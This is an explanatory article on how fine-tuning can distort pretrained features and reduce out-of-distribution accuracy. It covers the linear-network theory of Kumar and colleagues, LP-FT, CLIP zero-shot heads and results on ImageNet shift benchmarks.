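# Feature distortion during fine-tuning and methods that preserve pretrained robustness

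## Pretrained features, fine-tuning and shifted test data

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further on a particular task after it has already been trained on a large, general dataset. The first stage, called pretraining, may use hundreds of millions of images or a large part of the text on the web, while fine-tuning often uses only a few thousand labelled examples. Much of applied machine learning now works this way because a pretrained network usually reaches higher accuracy than one trained from scratch.

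A pretrained model often performs well on data quite unlike the fine-tuning set, but fine-tuning can remove part of that ability even while it improves accuracy on the task itself. One explanation, called feature distortion, is that fine-tuning changes the network's internal representation of inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data but leaves its representation of other inputs mostly unchanged, which makes the two inconsistent. Researchers have proposed several remedies, only some of which follow from this explanation.

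Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) give an example from satellite imaging in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The task is to classify satellite photographs into 62 categories of land use, such as "hospital" or "impoverished settlement". The roughly 20,000 labelled training images all show North America, while the test images include Africa and Europe. People who map poverty from satellite images face a similar problem, because they have many labels for rich countries and few for the poorer countries they most need to map. The network starts out pretrained on unlabelled satellite images.

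### A feature extractor and a head

It helps to write the network as two parts:

f(x) = v·g(x)

Here x is an image, g(x) is a list of k numbers called the features, and v is a list of k weights. The feature extractor g consists of every layer except the last, and the last layer, v, is called the head. A model with 62 categories has one v for each, and its answer is the category with the highest score. When the parameters of g matter, B stands for all of them, B₀ for their values at the end of pretraining, and g(x; B₀) for the pretrained features of x.

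The pretraining images had no labels, so there is no head for the 62 categories before fine-tuning. Practitioners usually initialize one with small random numbers or zeros. The two standard methods treat B differently.

Linear probing (LP) holds B at B₀ and trains only v. Each image's features stay fixed, so training is ordinary logistic regression on those features. For ResNet-50, the fifty-layer convolutional network in the satellite experiment, k is 2,048, and a linear probe trains roughly 127,000 weights and leaves more than 23 million unchanged.

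Full fine-tuning (FT) trains v and B together by gradient descent, with B starting at its pretrained value B₀. The training loss has no term involving the pretrained weights, so, as Kumar and colleagues point out, fine-tuning differs from training from scratch only in where it starts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a lighter alternative that freezes the pretrained weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, which is the product of two narrow matrices.

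### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, here North American images held out from training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source, here images from Africa and Europe. The experimenters choose settings such as the learning rate by ID accuracy and use the OOD images only for the final test. This simulates having no labeled data from the place where the model will be used.

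Both terms describe a relation to the *fine-tuning* data. The pretraining data may well have contained images like the OOD ones. Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion assumes that pretraining covered both kinds of input, though without task labels. This assumption is substantial but natural, because a model with no useful features for African towns would have little robustness there to lose. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) use "reference" and "shifted" data instead of these terms, because some of their models have not been trained on the reference data either.

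On the satellite task, full fine-tuning scored 56.5 percent ID and linear probing scored 49.1 percent. On OOD images from Africa and Europe, linear probing did better, scoring 36.6 percent against 32.0 percent for full fine-tuning. Linear probing still lost 12.5 points from ID to OOD, although its features had not changed. A drop from ID to OOD therefore doesn't measure what fine-tuning has done to the features, since the OOD images may be harder to classify or the pretrained features may be worse for them. Comparing two methods on the same OOD images is more informative.

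Even that comparison is uncertain here. The fine-tuned figure has a 90 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 3.5 points over three runs, and when Kumar and colleagues chose each method's settings using OOD data, full fine-tuning scored higher, 40.2 to 37.1. The satellite task therefore illustrates the set-up well, but evidence that full fine-tuning does damage has to come from other datasets.

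### The ImageNet family of test sets

Most of those other datasets derive from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the standard benchmark for image classification. Researchers fine-tune on ImageNet, then test on datasets that contain the same classes, or a subset of them, but a different kind of image.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, divide such tests into two kinds. A synthetic shift modifies existing images, for example with noise, blur, simulated fog or tiny adversarial changes computed to fool a classifier. A natural shift uses unmodified images collected in a different way. Across 204 ImageNet models, they found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones, and that only training on more varied data helped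 on several natural shifts. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, dispute the stronger claim that synthetic changes to training images never help on natural shifts. Artificially distorting the training images cut a ResNet-50's error on one natural shift from 63.9 to 53.2 percent, though such methods did little for others, such as a change of country. Research on fine-tuning has mostly used natural shifts, and five of them recur.

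ImageNet-V2 has the mildest shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images by repeating the original process as closely as they could, with the same photo-sharing site, a similar upload period and the same labelling instructions. Existing classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and could recover almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidates.

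ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style of the images. ImageNet-R (the R stands for "renditions") contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos, embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The instructions for the original ImageNet asked for photographs only, so a model trained only on ImageNet has seen almost no renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

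ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of images for 200 classes, discarded every one that the ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear pictures from the remainder by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after filtering, and 80 were included in the final set of 7,500 images. People classify about 90 percent of the set correctly. Because the images were filtered with a ResNet-50, scores on ImageNet-A partly reflect how much a model's mistakes differ from that network's. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and that accuracy rises steeply for stronger ones.

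ObjectNet consists of crowdsourced images collected with controls to vary each object's background, rotation and viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

### CLIP and a head made from class names

Fine-tuning has to start with a random head only when the pretrained model has no way to assign inputs to the classes. CLIP, the image model that OpenAI released in 2021, can already do this, so a large share of the experiments on robust fine-tuning use it.

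In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder g and a text encoder h, which map images and text to vectors of the same length. Each training step computes the similarity of every image to every text in a batch of N = 32,768 pairs, which gives N² scores. The loss rewards high similarity for the N true pairs and low similarity for the N² − N false ones, so CLIP in effect learns which caption belongs to which image.

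Classification reuses this ability. For each class c one writes a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and passes it through the text encoder. The score of class c for image x is then the similarity between the image's vector and the caption's:

score of class c = h(caption for c)·g(x)

This has the same form as v·g(x), with the caption's vector in place of v. The text encoder produces the head, one vector per class, without any labelled examples. A model used this way is called zero-shot. The best CLIP model reached 76.2 percent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million labelled images.

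The wording of the caption affects accuracy somewhat. A class name alone can be ambiguous, as with "crane" in ImageNet, which has one class for the machine and another for the bird. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by adding "a photo of a" before the class name and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 phrasings. For satellite images, they used variants of "a satellite photo of a" followed by the class name.

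CLIP's ready-made head performs poorly on satellite images. Radford and colleagues list satellite classification among CLIP's weaknesses, and Wortsman and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy below 30 percent on a version of the North America task. When a ready-made head is this inaccurate, fine-tuning is hardly optional.

When zero-shot accuracy is high, fine-tuning tends to raise ID accuracy but lower accuracy on some of the shifted sets. The following figures, in percent, come from a comparison in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) that includes a CLIP model before and after plain fine-tuning on ImageNet.

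| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.4 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1 | 36.6 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which follows ImageNet's data collection procedure, rises along with accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy drops on the test sets that look least like the training data or whose examples were chosen to be difficult. Averaging over all four sets would hide much of this difference.

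Some of the loss may come from the head rather than from changes to the features. When Radford and colleagues trained only a new linear head on CLIP's frozen features, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, while average accuracy over seven natural shifts fell slightly, with a loss of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R. The head generated by the text encoder was more robust than the one trained on ImageNet's labels, and Radford and colleagues said they had no confident explanation. The claim that fine-tuning reduces robustness can therefore refer to a loss relative to the zero-shot model, which even a linear probe may show to a small degree, or to a further loss relative to the linear probe. Because the linear probe uses the same pretrained features and training labels, any further loss must come from updating B.

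CLIP also offers a way to test the feature-distortion account, which attributes most of the harm from fine-tuning to the random head. One can fine-tune CLIP from a random head, as with any other network, or from a head built from the class names, as Wortsman and colleagues do. If the random head were the only cause, starting from the class-name head should prevent the harm.

### The puzzle

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts, four of them from the ImageNet family. On average, full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate on in-distribution data (85.1 percent versus 82.9) but about 7 points less accurate on out-of-distribution data (59.3 percent versus 66.2).

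The first result is expected, since full fine-tuning can adapt the features to the task and a linear probe cannot. The second is surprising because full fine-tuning can reach every solution available to the linear probe, by leaving B at B₀ and using the probe's v, yet it does worse on unfamiliar data. A shortage of training examples does not obviously explain this, since the training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million.

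The problem cannot show up in the training loss, because the loss is computed without OOD examples. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and these solutions may make the same predictions for North America but different ones for Africa. The solution that full fine-tuning reaches depends on the path gradient descent takes from the pretrained B₀ and an untrained v.

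## How a new output layer causes features to be distorted

Kumar and colleagues analysed this path in about the simplest network that has both a feature extractor and a head. Both parts are linear. The extractor is a matrix B with k rows and d columns, which turns an input x of d numbers into k features, and the output is

f(x) = v·Bx

A network like this can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. Training it is still harder than fitting a weighted sum, because the loss depends on the product of v and B, and many pairs have the same product. The task is regression with squared error, and the correct answers come from a network of the same form, with head v* and features B*. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps.

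### An example with two inputs

Suppose the correct answer is y = x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found a single feature with weights b = (1, 1). This feature already equals the correct answer for every input, so the output layer only has to learn the weight v = 1. The training inputs all lie on the first axis, and one is enough for the calculation, say (1, 0), where the correct answer is 1. The out-of-distribution test input is (0, 1), where the correct answer is also 1.

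Linear probing gives v = 1, and the resulting network is right at every input.

In full fine-tuning the loss is (vb₁ − 1)². It does not contain b₂, so b₂ stays at 1 throughout. The other two parameters change at the rates

dv/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)b₁

db₁/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)v

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ makes their right-hand sides identical, so v² and b₁² always change at the same rate and b₁² − v² stays constant. If the head starts at v = 0, that constant is 1. Training ends when the network fits the example, which means vb₁ = 1. The only positive values that meet both conditions are b₁ = 1.272 and v = 0.786.

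The fine-tuned network therefore computes x₁ + 0.786x₂, which is exactly right on the training axis but wrong by 0.214 at (0, 1). Training raised the product vb₁ from 0 to 1 partly by increasing b₁, so v only reached 0.786. This distorted the features, because b₁ grew while b₂ stayed the same. If b₂ had grown by the same factor as b₁, the network would have been right everywhere, even with v at 0.786.

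A head that starts too large produces the opposite error. If v starts at 2, the conserved quantity is −3, and b₁ shrinks while v barely changes.

| Head at the start | b₁ at the end | Head at the end, and output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.272 | 0.786 |
| 0.5 | 1.201 | 0.832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 1.817 |

Only the run that starts at v = 1, the head that linear probing finds, ends with the right head. The loss is already zero there, so training changes no parameters.

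Stopping the training early would increase the out-of-distribution error in this example. The error at (0, 1) is the distance between v and 1. The head starts at v = 0 and climbs steadily towards 0.786, so it never reaches v = 1, and the error is smallest when training ends. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model passes through a good solution and then moves away from it. Early stopping may be worthwhile for other reasons. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves an error bound for attention-based networks that start from pretrained weights and stop early, but the bound concerns new data from the fine-tuning distribution and does not address out-of-distribution error.

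The amount of distortion depends on which layer changes more easily. If the feature weights are (10, 10), the right head is 0.1, and gradient flow from v = 0 now gives 0.99995 at (0, 1), because a tiny change in the head is enough to fit the data and b₁ barely changes. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) derives exact solutions for this one-feature network, including the case where the two layers have different learning rates. A head that is large relative to the features makes the features learn faster, and a small one makes the head learn faster. With unequal learning rates, there is still a conserved quantity, but each squared weight in it is multiplied by the other layer's learning rate. If the head's learning rate in the original example is a hundred times that of the features, the output at (0, 1) is 0.995 instead of 0.786.

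### The same two facts in general

Nothing in the example depends on there being only two inputs. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, Y the list of correct answers, and r = XBᵀv − Y the list of the network's current errors. Gradient flow on the squared error gives

dB/dt = −2v rᵀX

dv/dt = −2BXᵀr

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0. The first equation then gives d(Bu)/dt = 0, so the features of u keep their pretrained values throughout training. Fine-tuning can therefore change features only within the training span S, the set of all linear combinations of training inputs. An ordinary test input has one component in S and another in the orthogonal complement S⊥, and only the features of the first component change.

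The second fact is the counterpart of the constant b₁² − v². The two rates above imply that the matrices vvᵀ and BBᵀ have the same derivative, so

vvᵀ − BBᵀ = constant

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for any two consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them, extending an earlier result for fully linear networks. They wanted to explain why gradient descent keeps the layers of a network at similar sizes without explicit regularization. This property, called balancedness, also applies to fine-tuning, where it means that the head cannot change much without the features changing too.

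Together, these two facts imply that a network fine-tuned from a random head must be wrong somewhere. If it were accurate everywhere, its head would have to be close to v*, because its features on S⊥ are still the pretrained ones. A random head starts far from v*, so balancedness requires the features to have changed as well, which they can do only inside S. But a head close to v* combined with changed features gives wrong answers inside S.

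### The lower bound on fine-tuning error

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues turns this argument into a number. At every moment t of fine-tuning, the mean squared error L on out-of-distribution data satisfies

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

Here w* is the vector of correct weights on the raw inputs, and ‖w*‖ is its length. The theorem assumes that within each of the matrices B₀ and B*, the rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, which fixes the scale of the features.

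The feature error ε is the distance between the pretrained B₀ and the ideal B*, after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. Differences in rotation are excluded because a head can undo them.

The head alignment error φ depends on where the head starts:

φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|

A head of zeros gives φ = ‖v*‖², and a random head does little better. For φ to be small, v₀·v* has to be close to ‖v*‖² or −‖v*‖², and Kumar and colleagues prove that a Gaussian random head will probably miss both, whatever its variance. Because φ depends on the square of v₀·v*, it is also zero when v₀ = −v*. The bound then gives no information, even though the head points in exactly the wrong direction and performs terribly.

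The angle θ is the largest principal angle between S⊥ and the row space of B₀. Each unit vector in that row space is a direction the pretrained features respond to, and cos θ is the smallest length that any of these vectors has outside the training span. In the example, b is at 45 degrees to the training axis, so the cosine is 0.707. If b lay along the training axis, the cosine would be zero, and fine-tuning would rescale the whole feature without distorting it.

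In the theorem, σ represents the size of the shift. It is the mean square of the out-of-distribution inputs in the direction where they vary least. As stated, the theorem requires these inputs to vary in every direction, but Kumar and colleagues remark that variation in more than k directions outside the training span is enough.

To apply the formula to the example, we rescale the feature to length 1, which makes it (0.707, 0.707) with a correct head of 1.414. Gradient flow from v = 0 then ends with an output of 0.625 at (0, 1), an error of 0.375. With σ = 1, the formula gives a minimum error of 0.243. This is decent agreement for a general bound, but the formula is best read as showing what the error depends on, because the proof drops constant factors and the bound weakens quickly as networks grow. With 2,048 features, √k alone divides the bound by 45.

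The minus sign in front of ε affects how much the formula can support. It means that worse features lower the bound, even though they should increase the error. Kumar and colleagues explain that the flaws of pretraining and the distortion from fine-tuning could in principle cancel. This happens in the example if the pretrained weights are changed from (1, 1) to (1, 1.272). Fine-tuning from v = 0 still ends with a head of 0.786, but now predicts exactly 1 at (0, 1), while linear probing predicts 1.272. They consider such a coincidence very unlikely but have not proved that it is.

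The other limitation is that θ is the largest of the principal angles, so the theorem guarantees an error in at least one unfamiliar direction, but not necessarily in most of them. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest angle could replace it, which would mean an error in every direction outside the training span.

### Comparing linear probing with fine-tuning

A minimum error for fine-tuning does not by itself make linear probing better. That takes an upper limit on the probe's error, and Kumar and colleagues derive one that is proportional to ε. It holds if the training inputs reveal something about every feature. (A feature that is zero on all the training data gives a probe nothing from which to learn its weight.) As pretraining improves, the probe's error therefore shrinks towards zero, while the error of fine-tuning stays above a fixed level. Theorem 3.5 states the consequence:

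L(linear probing) / L(fine-tuning) → 0 as B₀ → B*

The ratio converges in probability over the random draw of the training data and the initial head, and its fine-tuning error is the lowest that fine-tuning reaches at any time. So if the features are good enough, fine-tuning does worse than a probe even when the stopping point is chosen using the out-of-distribution data. The theorem gives no threshold for how good the features must be, though Kumar and colleagues derive an explicit one for Gaussian training data.

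In-distribution, the order reverses when the pretrained features are imperfect, meaning that no head on top of B₀ gives the correct function. Proposition 3.6 shows that fine-tuning then has strictly lower in-distribution error than linear probing, because fine-tuning can fit the training data and the probe cannot. This holds with probability 1 if there are enough examples to cover the training span, a mild condition on angles is met, and fine-tuning converges to a local minimum. With very few examples, even in-distribution test inputs fall outside the training span, and linear probing may then have lower error in-distribution too.

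The two results rest on different assumptions about the features. Probing does better out of distribution as ε goes to zero, whereas fine-tuning does better in distribution only if ε is above zero. Both can hold when the features are very good but not perfect, and this is where the theory matches the pattern of the experiments.

### The case for training the head first

The head alignment error is the only quantity in the bound that a practitioner can easily change. A probed head should be much closer to v* than a random one, so Kumar and colleagues propose LP-FT, which does linear probing first and then full fine-tuning from the probed head. LP-FT is perfect in the two-input example.

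The formal guarantee, Proposition 3.7, assumes perfect pretrained features. Under the same conditions on angles as before, fine-tuning from a Gaussian random head has positive out-of-distribution error throughout training, while LP-FT has zero error throughout. But with perfect features the probe already fits the training data exactly, so r is zero and the second stage of LP-FT changes nothing. The guarantee therefore covers only the case in which the second stage is unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues present it as a first step. They explain that their proof technique gives lower bounds on error, but a guarantee for LP-FT with imperfect features requires an upper bound, which they were unable to obtain.

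A slightly larger example shows what can happen there. The true function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Pretraining has produced a feature with weights (1, 0.5, 1), so it underweights the second input. The best probe has v = 1.2 and predicts 1.2 and 0.6 on the two training examples, where the correct answers are both 1. Full fine-tuning and LP-FT both fit the training examples exactly. The same balancedness calculation gives the outputs at the unfamiliar input (0, 0, 1), where the correct answer is also 1. The second row of the table repeats the calculation with a third feature weight of 0.8.

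| Third feature weight | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning from v = 0 | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

Full fine-tuning is the most accurate of the three methods in the first row, and LP-FT is the most accurate in the second. The probed head is a compromise between two training inputs that the feature represents unequally, and whether it suits the third input depends on chance in pretraining. Once the features have errors this large, the theory no longer predicts how the methods will rank. Kumar and colleagues ended a talk on the work by asking what to do when linear probing is "not so good".

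### Missing features and nonlinear networks

Pretrained features are imperfect in a more systematic way when the new task needs a feature that pretraining never learned. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies this case in a nonlinear network. Its units use ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The correct answer is the sum of m + 1 such units. Pretraining has found m of them, and the network has one spare unit, with very small weights, that could learn the last.

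Here the probed head is wrong even with unlimited data. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they tend to rise and fall together, and a probe compensates for the missing unit by giving the others too much weight. If m is 20 and the units point in perpendicular directions, each weight is about 4 percent too large. Once the spare unit starts to learn, these weights must shrink, and under ordinary fine-tuning the features change as they do. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT "only delays feature distortion". In their simulation, with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well in the first epochs but then deteriorated, and it ended up distorting the pretrained features about as much as full fine-tuning did.

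Their alternative is to train the head much faster than the features, as in the hundredfold case above. They prove that, in the limit where the head trains infinitely fast and the spare unit is vanishingly small, the spare unit finds the missing feature while the others stay fixed. The number of examples needed grows with the input dimension and does not depend on m. The proof assumes perpendicular features and an input dimension at least on the order of m². Their conclusion about LP-FT has less support, which comes from the simulation and an argument about the probed head. All the test data come from the same Gaussian distribution as the training data, so the results are evidence about whether LP-FT preserves features, but only indirect evidence about robustness to a shift.

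Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study imperfect pretraining in a diagonal linear network, where each input has its own hidden weight and its own head weight. They find that as the scale of the new head grows, the solution that fine-tuning reaches depends less on what pretraining learned, and in the limit pretraining has no influence. The row for v = 2 in the first table is a mild case of this, since b₁ fell by 45 percent there and v by only 9 percent. They also find that when pretraining had too little data, a network that adapts its features more freely can generalise better, even if the new task uses the same features as the old one. Their errors, too, are measured in-distribution.

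Kumar and colleagues list extending their theorems to nonlinear activations among the open questions. A weaker form of balancedness holds in ReLU networks. Du and colleagues show that for each hidden unit, the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow. This law fails for activations that do not scale in proportion to their input, and *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calculates by how much. Finite step sizes also break it, and *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) finds that they do so in a consistent direction, towards flatter minima. In the two-input example, a first step of size 0.1 from v = 0 lowers b₁² − v² from 1 to 0.96, so gradient flow is a fair approximation when the steps are small.

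The training span is harder to carry over. A typical ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers, and the training set has more than eight times as many images. These almost certainly span the whole input space, in which case S⊥ contains only the zero vector and Theorem 3.3, taken literally, does not apply. In a deep network, however, the gradient for each layer is still a sum over the training examples, with the inputs to that layer in place of x, so features change most for images that produce internal activations like those of the training images. This analogy with the theorem gives a plausible reason to expect distortion, but does not prove it.

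Kumar and colleagues suggest a way to restore the missing directions, those the training data don't cover. Near its pretrained weights, a large network behaves roughly like a linear model with one input for every weight. A ResNet-50 has far more weights than there are training images, so some directions in this linear model remain unseen. Kumar and colleagues leave this extension to others, and *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) carries out a version of it for language models. Exact solutions of the training path would resolve more questions, but those in *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), which cover two-layer linear networks, require inputs that vary equally in all directions, which rules out unseen directions.

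## How well the distortion account matches experiments

The theorems describe linear networks, so evidence that deep networks behave the same way has to come from experiments. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned models on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. One of the ten shifts is the satellite task, and four are from the ImageNet family. Two more go from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to STL, a different collection with nine of the same classes, and to CIFAR-10.1, a near-replica of CIFAR-10. Living-17 and Entity-30 keep the same categories but change the subtypes within them. In Living-17, for example, the training bears are black bears and sloth bears, while the OOD bears are brown bears and polar bears. The last shift, in DomainNet, is from sketches of 40 kinds of object to photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds.

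The theory assumes good pretrained features, so Kumar and colleagues matched the pretraining to the task. For ImageNet they used CLIP's ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All the other experiments used a ResNet-50, which was pretrained with CLIP for DomainNet, on unlabelled satellite images for the satellite task, and with MoCo-v2, which learns from unlabelled photographs, for the rest.

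The experiments used six learning rates for both full fine-tuning and LP-FT. The learning rate and stopping point were chosen by ID accuracy, and results were averaged over three runs of each method. On ImageNet, where training takes more compute, the experiments used three learning rates, with one run for each.

| Accuracy (percent) | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
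| ID, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| OOD, average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet, ID | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.6 |
| DomainNet, OOD | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Living-17, OOD | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10.1, OOD | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were the two near-replicas, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2.

The average gap depends heavily on three datasets. Probing led by 24.2 points on DomainNet, 18.2 on ImageNet-R and 17.9 on ImageNet-A, but by only 2.5 to 5.9 points on the other five shifts where it won. The median gap over all ten shifts is 4.5 points, while the average is 6.9.

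DomainNet has the largest gap but is the least typical case, because full fine-tuning did worse there even on ID data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 sketches may be too small. If so, a shortage of data may explain some of the OOD loss. Another run, on Living-17 with CLIP's ResNet-50, gives a cleaner comparison because full fine-tuning and linear probing had the same ID accuracy, 94.7 percent. On the unfamiliar subcategories, fine-tuning scored 67.3 percent and probing scored 78.6 percent.

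### Testing the conditions of the theory

The theory predicts that fine-tuning has lower OOD accuracy than linear probing throughout training, so stopping at the best point should not close the gap. Kumar and colleagues tested this by using OOD data to choose the learning rate and stopping point. Average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3 percent for full fine-tuning and 67.1 percent for linear probing, a gap of 5.8 points. The gap on STL shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and fine-tuning overtook linear probing on the satellite task. The prediction held on seven of the ten shifts. Two of the failures are the near-replicas, which the theory does not cover because they involve hardly any shift. The satellite task is a real exception unless its pretrained features were poor, which Kumar and colleagues think possible because ID accuracy was so low.

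An experiment on Living-17 tested the role of feature quality directly by replacing MoCo-v2 with a model from the older MoCo-v1 that was 10 percent less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning was now more accurate than the linear probe on OOD data, at 71 percent compared with 66. The weaker features lowered the probe's OOD accuracy by about 16 points and fine-tuning's by about 7.

CIFAR-10.1 serves as the test of the other condition, a large shift. As expected, fine-tuning won there by nearly 10 points.

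Both results agree with the theory, but they also have much simpler explanations. A probe cannot improve its features, so bad features should hurt it most. When the test data closely resemble the training data, the method that does better on one should do better on the other. Neither explanation requires a random head or features that have become inconsistent between ID and OOD inputs. Testing that part of the theory requires examining the features themselves.

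### How far the features move

Kumar and colleagues computed g(x) for each held-out image before and after fine-tuning and took the Euclidean distance between the two. The table gives average distances for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning, ID | Full fine-tuning, OOD | OOD relative to ID | LP-FT, ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 89% | 0.0011 |
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 85% | 0.0003 |
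| DomainNet | 2.076 | 1.600 | 77% | 0.0019 |
| Satellite images | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 115% | 0.0057 |

On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images more than those of OOD images, as the theory predicts. The difference is small but statistically clear, since each measurement is uncertain by only about 0.0001. The features of OOD images moved 89 percent as far as those of ID images, whereas in the linear model, features outside the training span do not move at all.

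This is compatible with the linear account. A brown bear looks a lot like a black bear, so most of its image may lie inside the training span, and its features should then move too. But the theory doesn't predict how uneven the movement must be to lower accuracy by 4.4 points, so a difference of 11 percent is weak support for it. The satellite result is the opposite of what the theory predicts, because the features of African and European images moved further than those of North American ones.

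The distance that features move is also an imperfect measure of distortion, because it includes harmless movement. If fine-tuning doubled every feature, or rotated them all together, the distances would be large, but a new head could completely undo the change. The Entity-30 and Living-17 experiments used the same MoCo-v2 network. Features moved about 60 percent further on Entity-30, but fine-tuning trailed the probe by less there (2.5 points, compared with 4.4 on Living-17).

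The evidence on LP-FT is much stronger. On Living-17 it moved ID features by 0.0011 and OOD features by 0.0009, nearly 20 times less than full fine-tuning did, and the reduction was larger still on Entity-30 and DomainNet. The theory predicts this reduction. But LP-FT also tended to reach its best ID accuracy at a smaller learning rate, which limits movement by itself. Comparing them at the same learning rate would show how much of the reduction comes from the head.

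Boursier and Flammarion found that LP-FT distorts features about as much as full fine-tuning, using a measure that avoids the problem with rotation and scale. After fine-tuning, they refit the head to the *pretraining* task and record the error, so only damage that a new head cannot repair counts as distortion. But their network had a missing feature to learn, and they trained it until it fitted the data almost perfectly, whereas on Living-17 the probe alone reaches 96.5 percent ID accuracy, which leaves little for the second stage to learn. Both findings may be right if LP-FT protects features mainly when the task requires little change. Applying their measure to Living-17 would test distortion better than the distances do.

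### Models for which fine-tuning wins

The later paper *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking on DomainNet. It compared full fine-tuning, linear probing and five methods that train a small number of parameters, including LoRA. It trained on each of DomainNet's six domains in turn and tested on the others. Linear probing had the lowest average OOD accuracy, at 61 percent, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73 percent. The other five methods differed little from one another.

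The study focused mainly on robustness to adversarial changes, which rose early in training and then fell while ordinary accuracy kept improving. OOD accuracy instead rose along with ID accuracy, levelled off somewhat lower, and fell slightly only after training had converged.

Several differences in the set-up could explain the reversal. Li and colleagues started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled set of 14 million images, mostly photographs, whereas CLIP's pretraining data also included sketches and paintings. They used the full DomainNet, with over 586,000 images, whereas Kumar and colleagues used about 20,000 training examples from a reduced version. They also reported the highest OOD accuracy that each method reached during training, which favours methods whose accuracy varies.

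The difference in pretraining looks the most important. Kumar and colleagues had written that they would not necessarily expect probing to win on DomainNet with features from ImageNet alone. But unlike the MoCo comparison, no experiment here changed only the pretraining. The theory could also be made to fit any outcome by calling the features good whenever probing wins and poor whenever it loses. It needs a measure of feature quality that is independent of the comparison, such as the ImageNet accuracy that separated MoCo-v1 from MoCo-v2.

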